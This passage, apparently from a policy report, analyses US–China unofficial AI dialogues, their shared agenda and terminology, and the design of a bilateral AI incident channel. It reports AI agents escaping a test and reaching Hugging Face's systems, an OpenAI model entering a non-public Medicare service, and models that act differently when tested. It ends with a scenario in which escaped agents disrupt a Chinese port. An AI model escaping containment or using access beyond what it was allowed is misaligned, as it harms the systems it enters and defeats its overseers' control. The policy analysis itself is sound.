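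Participants can also draw attention to a problem that busy officials have not yet noticed. Founders Pledge considers this the strongest argument for Track 2 talks, especially in China, where foreign charities can hardly fund policy campaigns. Its argument relies on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied the influence of Pugwash in the Soviet Union. He found that centralised power could help outsiders' ideas, because a general secretary who supported a proposal could override opposition from the armed forces and industry. China has a similar party structure, but Founders Pledge does not know how far the comparison holds. Centralisation would also let one sceptical leader block an idea.

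The dialogues can also help the two sides agree on terms. Founders Pledge says that the Brookings–CISS talks produced a common understanding of words such as "autonomy", and that this "may influence" the official talks. Its caution is justified. In their 2025 text, the National Committee's delegates wrote that Americans use "AI security" mainly for weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control, but many other specialists would put loss of control under "safety". In September 2026 the two governments could not agree on one English name for the technology. A glossary could not have resolved that difference, which had more to do with Trump's preferences than with any misunderstanding.

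Personal ties may matter most in a crisis, and Founders Pledge gives an unusually specific example. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military believed the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker, who worked at the Defense Department at the time, told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had sent warnings through Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks with American institutions. The warnings reached the department's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say no attack was coming.

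This is better evidence than most, because the source worked in the department that received the warnings and can say what it did next. Reporting on a call by General Mark Milley to his Chinese counterpart also supports the second half of the story. But only one unnamed person describes the part played by unofficial talks, and those talks are not known to have been about AI. The example makes it believable that an AI dialogue could carry a warning, though there is no known case of one doing so.

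### Did they put AI on the presidents' agenda?

The boldest claim for Track 2 comes from an anonymous participant in the Thailand talks, who told DefenseScoop that without such dialogues AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven planned results of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023. The participant said the subject was so complicated that somebody had to make officials on both sides comfortable with recommending it to their leaders.

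The unofficial dialogues began early enough to have influenced the presidents' decision to discuss AI. AI had become a topic in that group's talks around 2018, and the Brookings series began in 2019, several years before the presidents took up the subject. The Americans in the Thailand group also had the contacts to pass on what they learned. But by November 2023 the presidents had many other reasons to discuss AI. ChatGPT had made it a leading political subject within a year, and both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before the summit. Advisers could easily have put AI on the agenda without any influence from the unofficial dialogues.

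The participant was describing the value of their own work and named no official whom the talks had persuaded. The testimony still has some value, because a former senior official may have heard from old colleagues how the agenda came about. Confirmation from someone who prepared the summit for either government would be much stronger evidence, but none is known.

Hass's account of the Geneva meeting in May 2024 makes the claim harder to accept. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but Hass called it "shambolic". He said the diplomats had not prepared it and that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. By then, the Brookings–CISS talks had been going for more than four years. If unofficial talks had helped the presidents reach their decision, they had evidently done little to help the officials who had to carry it out. The talks may have convinced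 people that AI was worth discussing without helping them decide what to discuss, which would be a real but smaller achievement.

Track 2 talks may also have influenced the nuclear statement of November 2024. Experts in these talks were discussing the subject before the presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Shanahan cited AI in nuclear command and control as a reason to hold unofficial talks that could inform official ones. However, the United States had already made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so Track 2 talks aren't needed to explain the American position. It is less clear why China agreed in 2024. Chinese experts may have passed the argument from Track 2 meetings to their government, but American officials had also had six months since the Geneva meeting to make it directly. No known account from a Chinese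 official settles the question.

It is therefore plausible that the unofficial talks helped with both results, but there is no proof that either depended on them. They seem somewhat more likely to have influenced the nuclear statement, because it concerned a narrow technical question of the kind these experts had worked on, while by late 2023 almost any two leaders would have talked about AI anyway.

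### What evidence of influence would look like

The clearest sign that the unofficial dialogues influence governments would be an idea or phrase that appears in a dated Track 2 text and later in an official one. It must be specific enough that the governments were unlikely to have found it elsewhere. A particular procedure for investigating an accident would be convincing, but a call for "human control" is too common to prove anything.

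Testimony from officials would also help, especially if those on both sides independently said what they had learned from a dialogue and what they did differently as a result. Briefing papers or drafts could confirm their accounts. Evangelista traced how ideas from Pugwash moved through the Soviet system, but he wrote after the events. Comparable records of the AI talks may stay closed for decades, particularly in China.

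Any assessment of the dialogues' influence also has to count the recommendations that governments did not adopt. In the National Committee's text of October 2025, delegates recommended that the two governments hold talks on AI, and within a year the talks had started. But Biden and Xi had already agreed on such talks in 2023, so the recommendation was hardly new. Neither government has announced a ban on cyberattacks against AI data centres or a lab-led dialogue on loss of control, which were more distinctive proposals. The governments did agree to set up an incident channel, but it is not among the text's recommendations on AI.

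The exchange of testing practices that Bessent foresaw in November 2026 resembles the text's proposal on testing. He mentioned it in a speech to the National Committee, so the organisation clearly has access to the people who run the official talks. It is less clear whether he took the idea from its delegates, since scientists, companies and other governments had been proposing similar tests for years.

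The incident channel may have forerunners in other dialogues. The IDAIS scientists asked for incident reporting in Venice in 2024, and the Thailand group worked on investigating accidents. But the scientists had in mind a body of safety authorities from many countries, and governments have known about hotlines since the Cold War, so they could have thought of the channel without the dialogues.

The timing of the London statement is weak evidence that it influenced officials. The scientists met in April 2026 to discuss AI attacks by non-state actors, and a month later Bessent said that the planned official talks should keep powerful models away from such actors. But Tsinghua AIR reported on the statement only on 27 May, after the presidents had met, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) followed in June. Unless the scientists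 briefed officials privately before the summit, both groups were probably reacting to the same advances in AI-assisted hacking.

There is little statistical evidence so far on whether unofficial dialogues matter. Founders Pledge cites a study of conflict mediation by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, in which combining official and unofficial efforts was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. Founders Pledge calls this weak evidence. Unofficial talks may be more common in conflicts that were already easier to settle, and a method that works for mediating a war may not work between rivals developing a technology.

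### "Merely talking"

Participants in the dialogues know that sceptics suspect the talks are empty. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a Tsinghua CISS podcast episode by Chinese veterans of these dialogues, includes a segment titled "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" Fudan University's blunter translation has "merely empty talk". Xiao Qian hosted the episode, and her guests included Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute. The segments that follow are about building shared terminology and about the first-hand experience that companies can bring to the talks.

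The sceptics have good reasons for doubt. Participants do not run ministries, some read out prepared statements, and a series of dialogues can go on for years without producing anything an outsider can check. When Hass put the sceptics' case to Edelman, Edelman replied that participants "are not the government" and can never claim better access than official negotiators. He hoped only that they contributed better ideas than officials would otherwise have had. Shanahan said he could be cynical about the talks too, but thought the subject too important not to try.

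Edelman's reply is believable because it is modest, but his claim is hard to test. A government that can deny any connection with a Track 2 idea will seldom credit the participants for it later, so outsiders would see much the same thing whether the talks worked as he describes or did nothing.

The Thailand group's role-play is better evidence against the charge that the dialogues are empty, although only an American participant has described it. The well-connected Chinese experts who took part reportedly came to accept during the dialogue that principles alone would not be enough to help two armed forces handle an accident, and they went on to work on testing and investigation. Neither government is known to have adopted the standards the group was drafting.

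## Which subjects do the two sides discuss, and where do they agree?

The older dialogues between China and the West were mostly about weapons and war. By late 2026 many participants were discussing how to test general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities, what to do when the models fail, and how to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing them. Experts on both sides agree most readily about misuse by such non-state actors, and much less about anything that might slow down their own country's AI industry.

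### From weapons to misuse

The talks that CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held with European experts in 2024 and 2025 are a good example of the older agenda. Participants sorted the risks into categories, worked through scenarios, and then proposed confidence-building measures. In one scenario, a military system that advises commanders misidentified civilian ships, and the countries involved had no standard way to communicate about it. Another dealt with AI-enabled weapons on land and who would be responsible for unintended harm. According to CISS, one conclusion was that armed forces should slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to judge.

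Guest and Williams were already proposing other subjects in 2024. They suggested that Track 2 participants share safety methods that do little to make AI more capable, such as ways to detect when a system behaves abnormally, and discuss how to test models for abilities that would help them evade oversight.

People in both China and the United States were worried enough to make such talks possible. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by experts and officials from both countries, including some who feared that AI might escape human control or improve itself at an explosive pace. Scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that the default result of such an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic. However, Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their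 collection can't show how common these views were.

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 took place during this change, and writers still disagree about their subject. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the meeting focused on military applications. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) says the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks in technical detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Sun Chenghao's summary, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, is broader and lists the risks of AI technologies, global governance and "issues of mutual concern". All three accounts could be partly right if each delegation arrived with its own agenda.

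Misuse of AI by non-state actors became a central subject in 2026. It was a major topic at two meetings CISS held in Munich that February, one with Brookings and one with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Members of the American and Chinese teams published essays about it in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. In March, CISS published a Chinese-language collection on the same subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026).

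On 7 April, the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. Xiao mentions another incident, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese open-source model made by Z.ai helped contain the agent. Both events gave the two governments something more concrete to discuss than general principles.

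Testing has also become easier to discuss, because Chinese laboratories now have results to compare. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its findings were similar to his company's, according to Singer. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to test for loss of control. He also wanted specialists to discuss models that may behave differently once they recognise they are being tested, as reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

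The two sides still discuss military subjects. The only AI commitment that both presidents have put in writing concerns nuclear weapons, and Bessent presented military AI as a main achievement of the Shenzhen summit.

### What 40 documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which the United States and China already agreed. They compared the risks described and the ways of governing AI proposed in more than 40 important American and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' own rules for AI. They set aside topics that they considered too sensitive or too closely linked to existing tensions.

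Documents from both countries show strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Both express concern about unreliable systems and about algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect or understand. Both sides want many kinds of organisations to take part in governing AI, and both expect AI to help make people safer.

The two sides agree little on what a model may say. Wasil and Durgin quote Chinese standards from 2024 that require a provider to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The American statements they collected contain nothing similar. But under the same Chinese standards, providers should be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and many American researchers would endorse that.

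Siddiqui and colleagues turned their findings into four recommendations, each for a different group.

| Who should talk | About what | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments | Testing models for dangerous capabilities; keeping them from non-state actors | The official dialogue |
| Governments and companies | Technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail | The International Organization for Standardization, similar bodies or new forums |
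| Companies | Content provenance, meaning ways to show where a text, image or video came from | Existing industry groups, or separate talks with Chinese companies |
| Unofficial experts | New approaches to safety and governance | Track 2 |

The first recommendation has held up best. In May 2026 Bessent said the planned official talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is one of the recommendation's two subjects, although many other people had proposed it too. The last recommendation is too general to help much in planning a meeting.

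Agreement between documents is weak evidence that either government will act. It is easy to write that AI should be reliable, and a company's policy does not bind the state. The researchers were also looking for common ground and left out the most sensitive topics, so their results can't show how much the two countries agree overall.

American policy has also changed since then. The paper came out on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, so its American documents predate his second government. In June 2026 that government issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao says emphasise the malicious use of AI and tests of frontier models. A comparison made today might find more overlap on misuse and less on, for example, the role of international bodies.

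Even a jointly agreed text may not be enough to make an agreement last. Kimmel recalls that during Xi's 2015 state visit, the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber-theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. The agreement was short-lived and impossible to enforce, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent".

### What 13 specialists considered feasible

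Kimmel's own survey, published in September 2026, is more directly about what governments might do. Seven of the respondents were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track 2 talks. All 13 rated 12 possible subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks could lead to meaningful progress) and for value (the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

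Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they differed on whether it could work. The former officials rated the feasibility of only two subjects above 50%, which presumably means an average score above the middle of the scale. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already made a statement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software, which both countries rely on. The AI safety and Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

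Four subjects came out ahead when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three overlap so much that they could be one agenda item. For example, a terrorist who asks a model how to make a pathogen falls under all three. Kimmel thinks they did well because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align.

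The former officials have watched talks with China fail for reasons unrelated to the subject, so they may be better judges of what a government can deliver. But most of their experience was probably with other subjects, and they may underestimate how much AI has changed since Geneva. The second group knows the technical questions better, but it also has more reason to believe in dialogues on AI safety, since that is its own work.

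The survey had too few respondents to show which group is right. If one person in the smaller group changed a rating by two points, the group's average would move by a third of a point. The former officials were all Kimmel's professional contacts, and the other respondents were contacts or referrals. Some of the subjects on the list came from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue, so the list was not independent of earlier work.

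The survey also had no Chinese panel. Feasibility depends on both governments, so the results mainly reflect what people familiar with the American side expect China to accept. The survey is most useful for showing that specialists who agree on what matters may still disagree about what official talks can achieve.

Officials from both countries could rate biological attacks among the worst dangers of AI and still have little they could safely tell each other about them. Both countries worry about terrorists using AI for such attacks, but according to Brookings, R. David Edelman of its team doubted in July 2026 that Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive. Singer wants the two countries to exchange testing methods but warns them not to share specialised biological knowledge that goes into models.

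### What Chinese experts want to discuss

Chinese scholars, who do not speak for the government, have published their own proposals, many of them through CISS. Xiao complained in September 2026 that Beijing had not yet published a clear agenda for the official dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed subjects.

Her own agenda divides the risks into three groups, following the *International AI Safety Report*. She considers the first, misuse by non-state actors, the most promising for early cooperation. The two governments could identify kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. They could also make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible. The second is malfunctions, for which a joint technical working group could compare testing methods and ways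 of classifying risks.

The third group, systemic risks, includes the effects of AI on children, jobs and education. Xiao thinks these may be the least politically sensitive and so the easiest place to show goodwill. American proposals focus much more on security. MacCarthy and Schonander's initial list, for example, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The wider Chinese agenda would give officials something to talk about when relations are bad, but they could spend several meetings on education without reaching the dangerous subjects.

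In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao suggests widening cooperation to disaster forecasting, public health and early warning of infectious diseases. He is more cautious about military AI, and would build on existing principles before starting detailed talks. He also proposes extending human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, but admits that nobody has defined which systems this would cover. He would leave that question to Track 2 dialogues at first.

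Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more concerned with the terms of cooperation, and set three conditions in an essay that Concordia AI summarised in May 2026. First, both countries must share incident reports and testing methods, and China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Second, cooperation must be limited to high-risk issues such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that "AI security" does not become an excuse to restrict ordinary research, open-source models or the movement of scientists. Third, developing countries must have a voice.

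In the Chinese CISS collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that the danger of a technology depends heavily on where people use it. A biological design tool becomes highly dangerous when laboratories are poorly supervised, materials can cross borders, and practical know-how circulates online. In a country with weak law enforcement, even a small group could use AI to cause disruption far beyond its size. Qi concludes that American–Chinese cooperation should help developing countries manage the risks without making it harder for them to develop.

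Qi also wants cooperation to begin with small, separate steps. For instance, both countries could simultaneously put safeguards on what models say about chemistry and biology, without first agreeing on political values. This is close to Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, which MacCarthy and Schonander endorse. Each country would improve its own safety measures and share what it learns, without making its measures conditional on the other's.

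The Chinese experts disagree about who should lead. According to Concordia AI, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, wrote in May 2026 that only China and the United States could bring the world to effective governance. Cai warned the same week against a closed club of a few technological powers. Sun tries to reconcile the two positions by saying that cooperation between the two countries would reflect their responsibilities and not create a "G2".

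### The same words with different meanings

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called on countries to ensure that AI was "secure and controllable". An American official could easily sign a statement containing those words, but Kimmel points out that such terms can be meant either to protect users or to protect a country's own technology and national security against foreign threats.

If both governments promised that AI in their banks would be "secure and controllable", each could accuse the other of breaking the promise and be right by its own definition. An American safety tester would probably ask whether the model resisted misuse and whether its operators could stop it. A Chinese regulator might ask whether a foreign supplier could cut off the service or read the bank's data. An American model with excellent safeguards could satisfy the tester but not the regulator. A Chinese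 open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would satisfy the regulator if it ran on the bank's own computers, but it could fail the American test because users can remove its safeguards.

China and the United States both worry about foreign suppliers. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. A joint text would therefore have to say whether it covered dangerous behaviour by a model, dependence on a foreign company, or both.

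The word "security" causes a related problem. In the March 2026 collection, Xiao Qian translates "AI security" as 人工智能安全化, roughly "the securitisation of AI", which means treating AI as a matter of national security. She cites Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, and says the shift towards treating AI this way has weakened international cooperation. A British official could reply that security also includes protection against criminals and terrorists, and that this is the subject on which Xiao most wants to cooperate.

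The meaning of "human control" is also unclear, even in the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments accepted. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues describe it as an agreement to limit the integration of AI into the systems that control those weapons, which would be a much larger commitment. Sun calls it a "clear red line", while Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, considers it a mostly symbolic statement of principle.

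MacCarthy and Schonander have the most convincing reading. They argue that each government had its own reasons for wanting to keep humans in control, and that the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If so, the statement is likely to last because neither country gave anything up, but it is poor evidence that they could agree on a restriction that one of them did not already want.

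More precise definitions would help. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal by the American think tank IAPS, lists shared definitions of risks and incidents as the first task. But some vagueness is probably deliberate, because a statement is easier to sign when each side can explain its wording differently at home.

### What stays off the table

Most of these exclusions come from American experts writing about the official dialogue. Unofficial participants can be more flexible.

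| Subject | Why it should or probably will stay out | Who gives this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Economic talks already deal with them, and the US should not trade chips for safety promises | Kimmel; Singer |
| Pressure on China to restrict open-source models | China would see it as a way to hold back its companies | MacCarthy and Schonander |
| Chinese access to the most capable American models | It is politically unacceptable in Washington | MacCarthy and Schonander |
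| Censorship | The two sides will never agree | Kimmel |
| Details of nuclear forces | They are too sensitive for either side to be open about soon | Sun |
| Ways to make models reveal sensitive data | Sharing them could create new risks | Singer |
| Arms-control limits on AI | The sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data | James Andrew Lewis, a former negotiator with China |

The ban on discussing chips is meant to apply to both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander say that China should not use safety talks to get export controls lifted, and that the United States should not use them to limit the abilities of Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, agrees that export controls should be kept out of the talks but disagrees on the second point. He hopes for safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest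 ones on America's.

Access to American models became contentious after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so they could repair their software, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Chinese banks and hospitals may run some of the same vulnerable software as Western ones, which is a reasonable safety argument for wider access, but the model's abilities would also help an attacker.

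Open-source models will be the hardest subject to keep out of the dialogues, because they are part of the problem both sides most want to discuss. Almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download them, including terrorists. The American government does not restrict open models either and has encouraged companies to release them, so it would be asking China to impose limits it has not imposed itself.

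Some Chinese experts are more willing to consider limits than this suggests. In the March 2026 collection, Xiao Qian proposes that developers restrict the release of models with proven abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, or with advanced abilities to deceive. Sun suggests bringing the most capable models and key equipment into multilateral export controls, and requiring cloud companies to check who is training large models on their computers. He notes that existing controls mostly serve technological competition. Qi, in the same collection, would rather strengthen regulators than broadly restrict the spread of AI capabilities.

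## What would make the agreed US–China dialogue and incident channel work?

For the dialogue to produce results, people who understand AI models have to work with people who can commit a government, and in both countries these are mostly different people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and argues that it can hold the talks back even when both presidents want them. The paper blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on having generalist diplomats and White House staff run it. That can't be the whole explanation, since China's technical ministries also attended and Trump's government at first had little interest in such talks.

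| What the dialogue needs | American bodies | Chinese bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to negotiate | Treasury; State Department | Vice Premier He Lifeng; foreign ministry |
| Power over AI developers | No agency with clear power over releases | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
| Skill in testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Lab and other institutes |
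| Coordination of AI policy | Several White House offices, none clearly in charge | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) |
| Security and intelligence | National Security Agency; cyber agencies | Ministries of state security and public security; armed forces |

### The Chinese side

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is the most detailed public guide to the Chinese bodies, though he warns that parts of it are informed speculation. He wrote it after the Beijing summit of May 2026 but before the two governments agreed on the incident channel.

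The CAC, China's internet regulator, has the most power over developers. It makes them register their models and test them before release. For years these tests mainly covered politically unwelcome content, but in the past two years the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also turned their attention to cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the party commission above the CAC, so the CAC's warnings can reach China's top leaders quickly. However, the CAC has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials. Sheehan would give it a working group on testing and let somebody else lead the delegation.

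He would prefer the NDRC, the economic planning commission, to lead. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the commission to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but never announced this, and outsiders don't know how well the arrangement works. He Lifeng used to run the commission, and his protégé runs it now. Asia Society agrees that the NDRC is gaining influence but notes that it is not a technical agency and works mostly on data centres and industrial policy.

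The foreign ministry has the most practice talking to foreigners about AI, but it lacks technical staff and the rank to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the armed forces. Sheehan sees the same pattern throughout the system, where few of the people best placed to talk to Americans hold real power and powerful officials seldom have the experience or the wish to do so.

#### A network of institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutes, though it looks like the natural partner for CAISI, the American government's main centre for testing advanced models. Sheehan traces this structure to 2024, when the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the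 new body, and the government settled on an association, which Sheehan was told comes under the NDRC.

The association does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, would be an awkward participant because it is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to it. According to Asia Society, Chinese testers also lack the close working ties with developers that CAISI has, and do not seem to have arrangements to test models under classified conditions. The association's scientists could therefore explain to Americans how they test a model for dangerous abilities, but could not promise that a Chinese company would act on the result.

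### The American side and the Treasury

CAISI could not promise that either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it test their models, but it cannot stop them from releasing one. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

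Other American agencies have skills that CAISI lacks. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories have secretly tested whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Under the executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to a model before release so that security agencies can test its hacking abilities, but developers may refuse. American officials' most formal tests are therefore being designed around cyber operations, which are especially hard to discuss with China because the United States accuses it of hacking American infrastructure. Asia Society thinks it would be easier to start with biological, nuclear and radiological risks.

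Bessent leads for the United States because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks he was already running. This gives the two sides a strong connection at the political level, since he has Trump's confidence and his counterpart, He Lifeng, has influence over the NDRC.

Coordination within each government will be difficult. The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Bessent's small staff will have to coordinate agencies that are competing for control of AI policy. He Lifeng has a similar problem, since he is responsible for finance and trade but does not oversee the CAC or the armed forces. A warning about a runaway AI agent might have to pass from a company through CAISI, the Treasury, He's office and the CAC before reaching an engineer who could use it.

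Bessent also speaks about Chinese AI in more than one role. AsiaOne reported that, the day after the Shenzhen summit, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who received an alert from his department might reasonably wonder whether it was meant as a warning or an accusation.

The obvious remedy is to keep the two politicians in charge and have specialists work under them. Asia Society expects something like this to emerge over one or two years, with technical bodies comparing tests while diplomats and security officials oversee the work. For the incident channel, a plausible pair would be CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and CNCERT, the Chinese cyber emergency centre under the CAC, though neither government has proposed them.

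### The incident channel, step by step

Both governments said in September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. A week later, Bessent told Axios that he "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). So the September agreement settled that there would be a channel, but not how it would work. Almost no further details have become public since.

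| Question | What is public | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| What is a serious incident? | The US proposed incidents that amount to national security events | Any definition or list that both accept |
| Who decides? | Nothing | Whether each government judges alone or they judge together |
| Who sends and receives? | Bessent: a government reports incidents involving its own models | Which offices, and who staffs them at night |
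| How fast? | Bessent: swiftly | Any deadline |
| With what evidence? | Nothing | What the sender must show and may keep back |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the other side must reply, help or hold back |

#### What counts, and who decides

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American threshold comes from the New York talks. Bessent described the channel as a way to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's summary of the talks did not mention the proposal. Brown reports that the talks covered uncontrolled agents and non-state actors' use of AI for cyber or biological threats.

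The incident channel needs some threshold for reporting. Wang Zhiyuan (2026) reports in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, an essay on the Chinese website Huxiu, that Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience had recorded 1,664 incidents of AI escaping control by 9 August 2026. Most did no serious harm, and reporting them all would make the few important ones hard to notice. But minor incidents are also the easiest to discuss frankly, so the governments could review them at their regular meetings and keep the alert for emergencies.

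Wang's greater concern is who decides whether a threat to national security is serious. He writes that China insists on reciprocity, and that the channel would not serve both sides equally if only one of them wrote the definition. Other Chinese writers, such as Cai Cuihong, share this concern. Wang is a commentator and does not speak for Beijing, which has published no position on what counts as serious.

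Wang's further conclusion that China accepted the dialogue but not the hotline is too strong, because the Chinese text he quotes includes the channel. His claim that the channel existed only on paper is better supported, since he reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also called it conceptual.

The dispute over the threshold may be easier to avoid than to settle. If alerts are voluntary, each government can decide for itself when to send one, and the channel can start without a shared definition. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends this kind of design, a narrow bilateral channel for sharing information, with no enforceable commitments. The two countries would need a shared threshold only if failing to send an alert had consequences, as Yuyuan Tantian suggested it should. Consequences would make the channel formally stronger, but they would also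 give each side a reason to define incidents so narrowly that it could never be caught breaking the rule.

#### Who sends the alert, and when

According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A government can do this only if it knows about the incident, and in the United States the developer usually knows first. Bessent told Axios that even the government's reviews of models are voluntary.

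A government may not learn of an AI incident until months after it happens. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A US–China channel would not have helped during those three months unless the company had first told Washington. Rules requiring developers to report incidents promptly to their own government may therefore do more to make the channel work than any agreement between the two governments.

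The phrase "its models" is also ambiguous. A Chinese open-source model may be running in a third country, where neither Beijing nor the developer can see what it does. Sometimes the victim and the model's owner are in the same country. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Read literally, his formula would have had China report this to the United States, although the data was Chinese and an American company held it.

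Speed matters most when an incident looks like an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network, or launched a military cyber operation, could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. That is too little time to investigate, so a first alert would have to go out while its senders still knew very little, with corrections to follow. Both governments would have to agree not to treat an early mistake as a lie.

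#### Evidence and what follows

A government that receives an incident report will want proof, but AI offers little that outsiders can check. Wang contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors and satellites can count. Outsiders judging the seriousness of an AI incident depend largely on what the responsible party reports, and no third party has the right to examine its records.

The sender has reasons to hold back, because a rival would learn from a full log of an agent's actions how capable the model is and perhaps how to break into the same systems. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. In a cyber incident, this could mean the time, the network addresses the agent is using, the kind of system affected and whether anyone has stopped the agent. These facts reveal little about the model, and the other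 side can compare them with its own records.

The least developed part of the plan is the response to an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond. A minimum response would acknowledge the alert and name someone who will answer questions. A promise not to retaliate would be too much to ask, because a government could then attack and send an alert afterwards.

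### A breach at a Chinese port

Suppose some AI agents escape from a test at an American company and enter the computers that schedule ships at a large Chinese port. A similar escape happened in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when, according to Wang, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI test agents reached the internet.

At 2:00 the port's engineers see an intruder changing files and trace the traffic to a data centre in the United States. The cause could be an American military operation, criminals renting American servers, or an accident. At 2:20 the cranes stop. If this is an attack, other ports may be next, and officials in Beijing begin to discuss disconnecting networks and striking back.

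The company noticed at 1:50 that some agents were missing, but it doesn't know where they went. Nobody has yet said which American office it should call about a foreign victim, or which Chinese office would take the American office's call. The first message might reach Beijing the next day through an embassy, or through the press.

With a working channel, the company calls an American duty officer at 2:10. At 2:30 the officer sends a short text reporting that agents from a private test have escaped, listing the addresses they are using, and promising to disconnect those servers by 3:00. Chinese engineers find the same addresses in the port's records within minutes. When the intrusion stops at 3:00, officials in Beijing have some reason to believe the rest of the message.

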